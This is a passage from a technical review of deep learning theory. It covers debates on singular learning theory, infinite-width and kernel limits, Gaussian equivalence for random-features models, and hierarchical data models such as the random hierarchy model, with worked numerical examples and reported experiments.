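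Daniel Murfet, the coauthor of *Patterning*, conceded much of this in the comments on Skalse's post. Murfet wrote that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the learning coefficient is calculated from the map between weights and functions, so the theory does account for that map. That is true for any particular model, but Watanabe's general theorems don't establish which models give simple functions a low coefficient.

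Skalse is a critic of singular learning theory and Murfet a proponent, but Murfet thought the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD was probably bigger than Skalse did. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called the move from phase transitions in the posterior to stages in training "not a theoretically justified step", but one that leads to predictions researchers can test. Studying the stages in the 3-million-parameter transformer was one such test, and Murfet said it was still unclear whether the idea applies to very large models.

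Another commenter on Skalse's post thought people underestimate the gap, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorize instead. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives memorizing solutions some probability, and asked whether they turn up more often than that probability implies. Measuring this would be a more demanding test than the digit experiment, because a network that memorizes behaves very differently on new problems from one that has learned modular addition.

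### Infinite data

Watanabe's formulas become exact as the number of examples $n$ goes to infinity, but it is hard to say in general how large $n$ has to be for them to be accurate. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the errors could be very large, perhaps exponentially large, in networks with many parameters.

The infinite-data limit can also give the wrong picture of a nearly singular model. Suppose the loss in one direction is $w^4+0.0001\,w^2$. Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. But after a million examples, typical values of $w^2$ are around 0.001, where the first term is ten times larger, and the model behaves as if the coefficient were 1/4. The second term doesn't matter until there are around 100 million examples. For any smaller dataset, using the exact coefficient would overestimate this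 direction's complexity.

Murfet answers that whether the limit applies is an empirical question. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in toy models, but Murfet considered it open whether it would do so for language models. Skalse objects to the limit for a different reason, arguing that classical theory already explains why a well-behaved learner generalizes from unlimited data, and that the puzzle is how networks generalize from so little.

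### Infinite width

In the kernel regime, theorists can predict the average test error of a linearized network on any target function if they account for the structure of the inputs. The same theory reproduces power-law scaling and double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. It also helps explain why networks tend to learn simple functions.

Kernel theory's predictions become too pessimistic when a network can learn useful features. If the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions, nonlinear networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. Parity is an extreme case, where the target is whether the bits at a hidden set of positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Barak and colleagues show that a fixed list of features that works for every hidden set must be roughly as long as the number of candidate sets, unless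 the weights on the features are very large. For five positions among 50, that is about two million features. A single unit with a sinusoidal response can represent any of these parities with 50 input weights, and such units learned the smaller problems by gradient descent.

Learners with similar accuracy can also label the data differently. In the digit experiment, the neural tangent kernel had an average error of 1.69%, close to that of SGD. But in ten million samples from the kernel, Mingard and colleagues never saw the labelings that about a third of the SGD runs produced. They suspect this is because the kernel assumes an infinitely small learning rate.

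These failures come from the kernel regime, not from infinite width, since the feature-learning limit is also infinitely wide. The limit of infinite depth similarly depends on whether we shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. According to Simon and colleagues, transformers in these two limits reach different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

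Many theorists believe that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, a view Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving a partial differential equation on a computer, which means cutting continuous space and time into small steps, with finer steps giving smaller errors. In a network, width and depth take the place of space and time, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might be understood in the same way. If the hypothesis is right, being finite saves data, memory and computation but typically makes performance worse. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way would falsify it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

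In the ResNet18 runs from the previous section, higher learning rates and smaller batches went with better test accuracy. This counts against the hypothesis only if nothing else gives the same benefit, and a penalty on curvature might. Simon and colleagues also report that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, an idealized process with infinitely small steps and such a penalty closely reproduces the effect of a finite learning rate. The hypothesis is hard to falsify in practice because a critic would have to rule out every other way of getting the benefit.

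### How to tell whether an idealization is harmless

The most direct way to check an idealization is to relax it gradually. Suppose a quantity differs from its infinite-width value by 8% at width 256, 4% at 512 and 2% at 1,024. The remaining error is then small and predictable, so the infinite-width value is safe to use for wide networks. If the difference stays at 8% as width grows, the theorist has probably taken the wrong limit.

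When two quantities are large, their ratio may matter more than the size of either. In ordinary linear regression with $P$ parameters, $n$ examples and Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{P}{n-P-1}$$

to the expected squared error. If $P$ is fixed and $n$ is very large, this is close to $\sigma^2P/n$, in line with the $\lambda/n$ law for regular models. With 1,000 parameters and 2,001 examples, though, the true value is $\sigma^2$ and the approximation gives half that. Making both numbers a thousand times larger doesn't help. For the same reason, an infinitely large network on a fixed dataset is a poor model of scaling laws: it can fit the data perfectly, so it doesn't show how the loss depends on model size.

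How well the ideal learner describes a trained network also depends on what is being predicted. The posterior for $f(x)=abx$ predicts the function perfectly but is a bad guide to where the weights end up. In the parity problem, the ideal learner arrives at the same function as a successful network, but using it to estimate how much data or time the network needs gives an answer that is off by a factor of thousands.

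A steady trend as computation increases can still lead away from what an ideal learner would find. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the result of many rule 54 updates in one go. With more computation, the estimated epiplexity rose, probably because the networks were learning more of the patterns that travel and collide in the row. Past a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself. Extrapolating from the smaller budgets would have suggested an ever more complicated program. Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

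## Gaussian equivalence: when only means and covariances matter

The exact error formula for linear regression in the last section required Gaussian inputs, which follow a bell curve in many dimensions. Pixels, words and the outputs of hidden units do not. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that a model trained on non-Gaussian features often has the same training and test error as it would on Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. (The covariance measures how strongly each pair of features varies together.) Where the claim holds, theorists can calculate a complicated model's learning curve using a much simpler model.

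### The proportional limit

The claim concerns a limit in which the number of examples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of features $p$ all grow in fixed proportion. If $n=3d$ and $p=2d$, for example, increasing $d$ from 100 to 1,000 increases $n$ from 300 to 3,000 and $p$ from 200 to 2,000. In the classical statistical limit, only $n$ grows, and the data eventually determine every weight. In the proportional limit, the number of examples per weight stays the same, so a gap between training and test error remains however large the problem gets. Both errors still approach definite values because the random details of a particular dataset average out.

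### Random features

The standard example is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights $W$ are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Suppose the inputs $x$ have independent standard Gaussian coordinates and each of the $p$ rows of $W$ has length one. The input to each hidden unit, $u=w\cdot x$, is then also a standard Gaussian. We can split the unit's output into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

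$$\sigma(u)=\mu_0+\mu_1u+\sigma^{\perp}(u)$$

If $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the constants are

$$\mu_0=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}[G\,\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_\star^2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2$$

$\mu_0$ is the unit's average output, $\mu_1$ is the slope of the best straight-line approximation, and $\mu_\star$ is the typical size of the remainder. For the common activation function ReLU, which outputs $\max(u,0)$, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. The slope is half the average of $G^2$, or 0.50. The average squared output is also 0.50, so $\mu_\star=\sqrt{1/4-1/(2\pi)}\approx0.30$.

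Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainder with noise:

$$\sigma(Wx)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_0\mathbf{1}+\mu_1Wx+\mu_\star z$$

where $z$ is a vector of standard Gaussian numbers, independent of the input and of one another. This looks wrong, because the remainder isn't random. For ReLU it is exactly $|u|/2-0.40$, which anyone who knows the input can calculate.

The replacement is plausible because the output layer only uses a weighted sum of the features. With 1,000 inputs, two random rows of $W$ typically have an overlap of about 0.03. The linear parts of the two units have a correlation of 0.03, but the correlation between their remainders is below 0.001 because it depends on the square of the overlap. If no single unit dominates the sum, the central limit theorem therefore suggests that the weighted sum of the remainders behaves like a weighted sum of independent Gaussian noise.

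This argument assumes that the output weights do not depend on the input, which holds for new examples but not for the training examples. If a model fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly, its outputs on the training set take only those two values, so they are not Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the argument cannot be repaired, since the outputs on training examples are generally non-Gaussian even when the features are Gaussian. Their proof instead gradually turns one dataset into the other and bounds how much the lowest achievable training error changes along the way.

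### Only the linear part of the target

The replacement features contain no information about the input beyond $Wx$, which is linear in $x$. In the proportional limit, a random-features model can therefore learn only the linear part of its target. The noise also adds $\mu_\star^2\|a\|^2$ to the test error of a model with output weights $a$.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, tested this with $d=100$ inputs, 300 examples and ReLU units. One target was $x_1$ plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two were $x_1+(x_1^2-1)/2$ and $x_1+x_1x_2/\sqrt2$, which replace the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance. The test errors were very close in all three cases, so the model gained nothing from the absence of noise in the last two. Adding hidden units doesn't help until their number approaches the order of $d^2$.

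Once we rescale the penalty on large weights, their formula for the test error depends on the activation function only through the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$, which is about 1.66 for ReLU. The formula also reproduces double descent, with the error peaking where the number of features equals the number of examples.

### What the theorems cover

Mei and Montanari proved their formula for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. They assumed that the inputs and the rows of $W$ are uniformly distributed on a sphere, and that the nonlinear part of the target is a random function, so the proof does not strictly cover the fixed functions in their experiment. They then showed that the model with Gaussian features has the same formula.

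In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) allowed $W$ to come from training, as long as its rows do not overlap too much on average. They also allowed small groups of features to depend strongly on one another. They proved that a few weighted sums of the features are jointly close to Gaussian if no single weight is too large and the weights avoid certain directions in which the dependencies add up. The conditions are stricter for ReLU than for odd functions such as tanh. The theorem applies to weights fixed in advance, and they only conjectured that it extends to weights learned from the data and to inputs made by deep networks.

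They tested the conjecture with image generators trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The theory exactly predicted how the test error of a network with two hidden units fell during training. Both layers of this network were trained, so Gaussian equivalence at the level of the inputs does not restrict a network to linear functions. But another small network computed the labels from the random numbers fed to the generator, which is a much simpler rule than real labels follow.

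*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) gave the first proof for learned weights that went beyond least squares. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, random Gaussian first-layer weights, and labels that depend on a single direction of the input. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) and the penalty strongly convex, so that a single set of output weights is best. The paper proves that the training error matches that of the Gaussian model and, with one further assumption, that the test error does too. The activation function must be smooth and odd, which excludes ReLU, but in the paper's simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the match was already close for ReLU too.

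Saeed and Montanari dropped the requirement that the loss be convex. Their main condition is that a best-fitting set of weights lies in what they call a domain of Gaussianity, a set of directions along which the features look Gaussian. For independent features, this means no single feature has a large share of the weight.

Saeed and Montanari also give an example where the equivalence of training errors fails. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the weight vector must have length one, and the loss is zero only when the output is +1 or −1. A model that puts all its weight on one input has zero training loss. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, the training loss stays above zero if there are enough examples per weight. Saeed and Montanari show that concentrating the weights like this is essentially the only way the equivalence can fail.

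Their results on test error are weaker when a model has enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, as large networks often do. They prove that, under certain conditions, the lowest and highest test errors among all near-perfect fits match those of the Gaussian model, but the fit that gradient descent finds may have a test error anywhere in between. They also extend the equivalence to the features of the neural tangent kernel. That theorem requires the slope of the activation function to average zero, which rules out every increasing function, but their simulations with tanh, an increasing function, still agreed with the Gaussian model. Others have extended the equivalence to random features with several layers, according to *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023).

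### Tests on real images

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, tried the Gaussian formulas on data that meet none of these conditions. They trained a three-layer network to tell garments worn above the waist from those worn below it, using all 70,000 small pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. They removed the network's last layer, which left 2,352 features, and fitted a new one by ridge regression on smaller samples. They predicted the errors from the covariance of the features and their correlation with the labels, both measured over the whole dataset.

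The predictions very closely matched the measured training and test errors for features taken from different stages of the network's training, even though the features changed a great deal. Their covariance matrix had full rank at the start but a rank of 380 after 200 passes through the data, so the features then varied in far fewer independent directions. The formulas also predicted the errors for handwritten digits with 1,953 ready-made features, including the height and position of the double-descent peak. The predictions began to drift from the measurements when the sample was close to the size of the full dataset.

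This success is weaker evidence for Gaussian equivalence than it looks. The solution of ridge regression and its squared error depend only on covariances, and random matrix theory shows that the relevant properties of covariance matrices are the same for many kinds of data. Other measures of error can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data even when the covariances match. Suppose a model's output is the correct label, +1 or −1, plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its mean squared error is 0.09, and its output has the wrong sign in 0.04% of cases. If the output and label were jointly Gaussian with the same variances and covariance, the mean squared error would still be 0.09, but the signs would disagree in 9.3% of cases.

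Loureiro and colleagues found a clear mismatch when they predicted classification error instead of squared error on Fashion-MNIST. The theory also failed for logistic regression, a standard classification method, on real CIFAR10 photographs. It worked well on artificial images generated to resemble CIFAR10 and labelled by another network. Both the images and the labels differed between these two experiments, so we can't tell which caused the failure. The model's outputs on the real photographs did deviate visibly from a bell curve, especially in the tails.

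Much of the confusion about whether real data are "universal" comes from conflating different claims. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) distinguishes three: that the errors match those of a Gaussian model, that the outputs on new examples are Gaussian, and that the learned weights are Gaussian. The ridge regression results support only the first claim.

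### Clusters

Suppose the inputs fall into four equally common clusters, all with the same round shape. In two of the $d$ coordinates, their centers are at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and the label is + for the first two and − for the others. The label is uncorrelated with every coordinate, so a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance preserves no information about the label. Gaussian equivalence predicts that random features will do no better than guessing when $n$ is proportional to $d$.

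This prediction is right for random features. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) found that random features and kernel methods need on the order of $d^2$ examples to beat guessing on mixtures of this kind, unless the clusters are extremely far apart. Networks with a few hidden units get close to the best possible accuracy with on the order of $d$ examples. For $d = 1{,}000$ inputs, that is roughly a million examples versus a few thousand. The equivalence fails for the trained networks because they find the directions along which the data form separate clusters.

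Theorists can preserve clusters in the data by modeling each one as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance. In 2023 Dandi and colleagues proved universality laws for such mixtures in generalized linear models, which apply a fixed function to weighted sums of the features.

### Labels that depend on higher-order structure

The parity labels from the last section are an extreme case. The bits are uncorrelated with one another and with the label, so the labels are pure noise in the matching Gaussian model, although a network can learn parity.

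Some of this structure returns when $n$ and $p$ grow faster than $d$. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) proves a Gaussian equivalence when they grow as powers of $d$. Its Gaussian model has coordinates for products of inputs, such as $x_1x_2$, as well as for single inputs, so with enough examples it can also learn nonlinear functions.

But *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the equivalence can fail when $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion to $d^2$. The paper replaces it with a hybrid model that keeps a few directions of the input non-Gaussian and treats the rest as Gaussian. This model's test error matches that of the random features. *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024) finds that when one direction dominates the input covariance,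 the correlation between input and label determines whether random features behave like a linear or a nonlinear model.

### Features changed by training

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the equivalence still holds after training the first layer for any fixed number of gradient steps, if the learning rate doesn't grow with the network. This is because $W$ then stays close to its random starting point.

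A single step with a much larger learning rate is enough to break it. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) models such a step as adding a multiple of one learned direction $v$ to the rows of $W$. In the simplest case, every hidden unit's input then shifts by the same amount $s$, which is proportional to the projection of $x$ on $v$. The three constants now depend on the input. For ReLU, we can calculate them from the same definitions with $\sigma(G+s)$ in place of $\sigma(G)$:

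| Shift $s$ | $\mu_0$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The average output rises by 0.32 between the first two rows and by 0.68 between the last two, so it is a curved function of the projection. The output layer can use this curvature to learn a nonlinear target along $v$. The ordinary equivalence no longer holds, but the features still behave like Gaussian ones among inputs with the same projection on $v$. This conditional equivalence lets us calculate the test error of a network trained with one large step, followed by ridge regression on its output layer.

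### Why generality has a price here

The original theorem covers so many kinds of features because only their means and covariances affect its result. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as a set of photographs looks like blurred clouds, without edges or objects. If a method has the same error on the noise as on the photographs, it isn't using the edges. Deep networks do use them, and they find directions in which the data are far from Gaussian. The condition in Saeed and Montanari's theorem rules out such directions.

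Each replacement restores something that the covariance leaves out, such as the clusters or the learned direction, but the theorist has to know what to restore. The Fashion-MNIST experiment avoided this problem by measuring the covariance of features that a network had already learned. The formulas could then predict how well a new last layer would perform, but they could not have predicted the fall in rank from 2,352 to 380 that made those features different from random ones.

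### Attention

Extending the equivalence to transformers is harder because attention turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so each number depends on all the scores in its row rather than on just one. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) proves the first result of this kind, for attention with random weights. It shows that a linear model correctly describes the bulk of the attention matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) studies attention with several heads.

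The 2025 theorem concerns a network before training and doesn't cover training or test error. Describing the bulk also wouldn't be enough to detect the kind of learning seen in the one-step model, because adding a single direction to a large matrix can move a few singular values far from the others but leaves the distribution of the bulk unchanged.

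## Mathematical models of the structure in natural data

To explain how deep networks learn the structure that Gaussian models leave out, theorists need a model of data that includes it. They have to make some assumptions about the data, because no learner does well on all possible data.

### No free lunch

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, each of the eight strings has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two can be filled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any guess about either label is right half the time, whatever the six labels were. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible labelings, every learner has the same error on inputs it has not seen. A network that recognizes new photographs must therefore be relying on something that real labelings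 share and most possible labelings lack.

The tendency of similar inputs to have similar labels can't alone explain how networks learn from realistic amounts of data. With $P$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the distance between neighboring examples shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$. By one estimate, the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million, vary in roughly 50 dimensions, so halving the distance between neighbors would take $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as many photographs.

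### What a data model has to do

A generative data model is an explicit random procedure that produces artificial data with a chosen structure. It has to be simple enough that we can calculate how much data a learner needs. Its data should also be much easier for deep networks to learn than for shallow ones, since depth clearly helps on real data. Finally, the model should match statistics that researchers can measure in real text or images. This is difficult because, as Simon and colleagues put it, real data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

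Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová introduced the hidden manifold model in 2020. It draws a short list of random numbers, say 10, and turns them into a long input, say 784 pixels, by taking weighted sums of them and applying a nonlinear function to each sum. The inputs lie on a curved 10-dimensional surface, or manifold, and the label depends only on the 10 hidden numbers. The model can be solved with the help of Gaussian equivalence.

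Low-dimensional inputs and smooth labels don't explain why depth helps. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that kernel methods can already exploit both. If the label depends on only a few directions of the input, one hidden layer is enough.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues instead built their model around a hierarchy. A picture may contain a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. In the random hierarchy model, a class label expands into a string of $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on through $L$ levels. The learner sees only the label and the bottom row of $d=s^L$ symbols. Each label or symbol has $m$ possible expansions, called synonyms, and the procedure picks one at random every time. The lists of synonyms are drawn at random once and then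 stay fixed. Two different symbols never share an expansion, so the bottom row determines the label.

Take 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$. The label expands into two symbols, then four, then eight. This involves $1+2+4=7$ choices among 8 synonyms, so each class contains $8^7$ inputs. With $n_c$ classes, the total is

$$P_{\max}=n_c\,m^{\frac{d-1}{s-1}}$$

which is $8\cdot 8^7=16{,}777{,}216$ here. That is every possible string of eight symbols, so the inputs don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The labels aren't smooth either, as changing a single symbol can change the class.

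Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, on many versions of this task. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of what guessing would give. The number of examples this took closely followed

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L$$

For the example, this is $8\cdot 8^3=4{,}096$ examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The formula is derived for large $m$, so it gives only the order of magnitude. A fourth level would double the length of the input and require about 33,000 examples, while the number of possible inputs would rise to $2.8\times10^{14}$.

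### Finding synonyms by counting

Suppose we count how often each of the 64 possible pairs of symbols appears at the start of the input in each class. The label influences a pair only through the hidden symbol that produced it, so synonyms (pairs produced by the same hidden symbol) have the same true class frequencies. Pairs from different hidden symbols usually have different frequencies, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by grouping pairs with similar counts, without seeing the hidden symbols.

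The counts have to be accurate enough. With 4,096 examples, each pair appears at the start about 64 times, or 8 times per class. Chance alone makes a count of 8 vary by about $\sqrt8$, or 35%. The true frequencies vary between hidden symbols by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}=\sqrt{\frac{64}{512}}\approx 35\%$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols. With far fewer examples, the noise drowns out these differences. Setting the noise, $\sqrt{n_c mv/P}$, equal to the signal gives $P=n_c m^L$, the same number that the networks needed.

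Once a network has identified the synonyms, it can treat each pair as one symbol, which leaves four symbols instead of eight, and then repeat the process. To see if trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped pairs for their synonyms and measured how much the activations changed. In the 8-class example, swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting the activations from the second layer on, and swaps at the next level up stopped affecting them from the third layer on. This insensitivity appeared at about the training-set size where the test error fell. They also proved, for a simplified network that sees only one pair, that a single step of gradient descent changes the weights according to these same counts.

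Alternating gradient steps with explicit clustering reduces the number of training examples needed by a factor of $\sqrt{n_c}$ compared with gradient descent alone, to about 1,450. Even an ideal learner would need at least about 160, because the rules in this case contain about 490 bits of information and each label provides at most 3.

### Why depth and correlations are both necessary

In tests with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to $P_{\max}$. If the same holds with three levels, they would need a sizable share of the 16.8 million inputs. A shallow network can learn how individual pairs relate to the label, but it has no later layers to combine the symbols that the pairs stand for.

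Depth alone doesn't solve the problem. Deep convolutional networks in the kernel regime still made errors after training on nearly all possible inputs, even when their filters matched the hierarchy. They learned the correlations between pairs and labels but couldn't build new features from them.

A hierarchy isn't enough to make the task learnable either. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a version whose rules make every pair equally common in every class, so counting pairs doesn't help identify the class. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this is the parity problem. With larger vocabularies, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The original task is therefore learnable because its hierarchy also affects simple statistics, such as how often each pair appears in each class.

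### Grammars that require parsing

The random hierarchy model is a simple context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into strings. Its hidden variables form a tree, whereas those of the hidden Markov sources used to study belief states form a chain. The tree always has the same shape, so a symbol's position determines which other symbols it is grouped with. In natural language, the shape varies between sentences, so the grouping has to be inferred from the words, which is called parsing.

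In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on strings generated by grammars whose rules each produce two or three symbols. The strings were up to 729 symbols long, and most of the grammars used only three visible symbols, so short stretches of a string can be parsed in many ways. The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which works out which grammar symbols could have produced each short stretch and combines neighboring stretches into longer ones.

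Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the transformers usually completed it without breaking a rule. On the hardest grammar, a linear probe recovered the hidden symbols at each level from a transformer's last layer with 93% to 100% accuracy, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network. Attention also tended to link the end of one unit to the end of the unit next to it, as dynamic programming would require. These results are good evidence that the networks represent the tree, but they don't establish which algorithm the networks run.

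The original GPT-2 labels each token with its absolute position. On the hardest grammar, using attention based on the distance between tokens instead brought the model's next-symbol probabilities about ten times closer to the true ones. Even replacing the learned attention with fixed, uniform averages worked better than the original design. DeBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens, represented the symbols near the top of the tree less well, perhaps because the nearest 20 or so tokens are usually enough to fill a gap.

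Allen-Zhu and Li did not address how much data this takes. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) extended the counting argument to trees of varying shape in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. The network has to predict the label at the top of a tree whose rules each produce two or three symbols. A pair of adjacent symbols can therefore be a complete unit, part of a triple, or two neighbors from different units. They proved that with a large vocabulary and exact statistics, an algorithm can still recover the rules from the correlations of pairs and triples with the label. The algorithm first subtracts the part of each triple's correlation that comes from the pairs inside it.

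They conjecture that deep networks need as much data as it takes to measure these correlations. In one setting, this predicts that the amount of data needed grows as the square of the vocabulary size. A convolutional network, a transformer and a network with the parsing steps built in all followed the prediction, differing only in the coefficient. The network with built-in parsing needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the convolutional network fell in between. All the trees in these experiments have the same depth, unlike those of real sentences.

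### When weight sharing changes the exponent

The choice of architecture has a larger effect when the task is to predict the last token instead of a label. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, studied this task with the original fixed tree. The clue to a hidden symbol is now its correlation with the last token, which gets weaker the further apart they are in the tree. Using $\ell$ levels of hidden symbols requires a training set of about

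$$P_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}\ \text{(transformer)},\qquad \bar P_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}\ \text{(convolutional network)}$$

where $f=m/v^{s-1}$ is the fraction of possible strings that the rules use. One of their experiments had $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and four levels, for which the formulas give:

| Tokens the network can use | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
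| Last 8 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| Last 16 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The difference comes from translation symmetry, which means that the same rules apply at every position. A convolutional network has this symmetry built in. When it learns to recognize a hidden symbol close to the last token, where the correlation is strong, it can recognize the same symbol everywhere. It can then correlate the last token directly with distant hidden symbols instead of with the visible tokens below them. A transformer has to relearn the rules at each distance, from correlations that weaken as the distance grows. The theory predicts that the reducible loss in this experiment falls as $P^{-1/2}$ for the transformer and $P^{-1}$ for the convolutional network, and the measured curves agree.

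As a control, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. It learned as fast as the convolutional network for the first two stages, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Weight sharing therefore accounts for most of the convolutional network's advantage at the later stages. In the classification task, however, weight sharing does not help the network find the lowest-level synonyms faster, because averaging over positions weakens the signal and the noise equally.

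The comparison favored the convolutional network, because its filters exactly matched the branches of the tree and the transformer had attention layers but no feedforward layers. Still, the result shows that an exponent can depend on the architecture even in a theory based on the statistics of the data. On real text, Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in exponents between transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, but they did not test convolutional networks.

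### Tests on real images and text

The 2023 paper includes a rough check against CIFAR10, which has 10 classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, $n_c m^L$ is between 1,250 and about 34,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured $m$ or $L$ for photographs, and with four levels and 15 synonyms the estimate would be about 500,000, ten times the size of the CIFAR10 training set.

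Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, provide a much better test. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added a controlled amount of noise to an image and then let a diffusion model remove it. They calculated that, for hierarchical data, the class should change abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features should change gradually. An object of a different class should therefore contain some of the original image's details.

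They repeated this with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using the layers of an image classifier to compare each original with its new version. The last layer's output changed sharply about halfway through the noising process, whereas the early layers' outputs changed smoothly. Beyond that point, the two images were more similar in the early layers than in the last one. In one case, a car turned into a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. The comparison assumes that the classifier's early layers represent low-level features and its later layers high-level ones, as other research suggests.

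In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of the data change together. When a hidden symbol high in the tree changes, so does a whole block of tokens below it. They measured the typical size of these blocks with a susceptibility, which is 1 if every token changes independently and 5 if tokens always change in groups of five. (This differs from the susceptibilities in singular learning theory.) The hierarchical model predicts that the blocks are largest at the noise level where the class changes.

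In a diffusion language model tested on Wikipedia text, the distance over which changes were correlated did peak at an intermediate noise level. In images, the agreement was qualitative. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the peak for images at 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process, where the class also changes. Magnets and many other physical systems show similar peaks near a phase transition, so the peaks are weaker evidence for a hierarchy than the surviving details are.

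The counting argument also applies to training a diffusion model. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that higher-level rules take more data to learn. A model trained on a moderate amount of data should therefore produce samples that make sense locally but not as a whole.

### The charge of circularity

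These models may encode what their designers already believe. Someone who thinks language is hierarchical can generate hierarchical data, train a network with matching layers and find that it does well, but this doesn't show that networks tend to learn hierarchies from real text. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule, and neither recurrent models nor transformers consistently followed the grammar. Their own result favors convolutional networks, even though transformers dominate language modeling. They suggest that attention might be better suited to trees of varying shape, but in later experiments by Parley and colleagues, the convolutional network still needed less data than the transformer, at least for classification.

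The strongest evidence against circularity is that the hierarchical model made a prediction about real data that could easily have failed. It predicted that small details can outlast the class under heavy noise, whereas earlier researchers had reported that only large-scale features survive. The ImageNet experiment supported the hierarchical model. Sclocchi and colleagues also found that Gaussian mixtures, which have an abrupt change of class but no hierarchy, could not reproduce the full pattern. These results make a hierarchy in images more plausible, but they don't confirm the details of the random hierarchy model, such as its fixed tree or equally likely synonyms.

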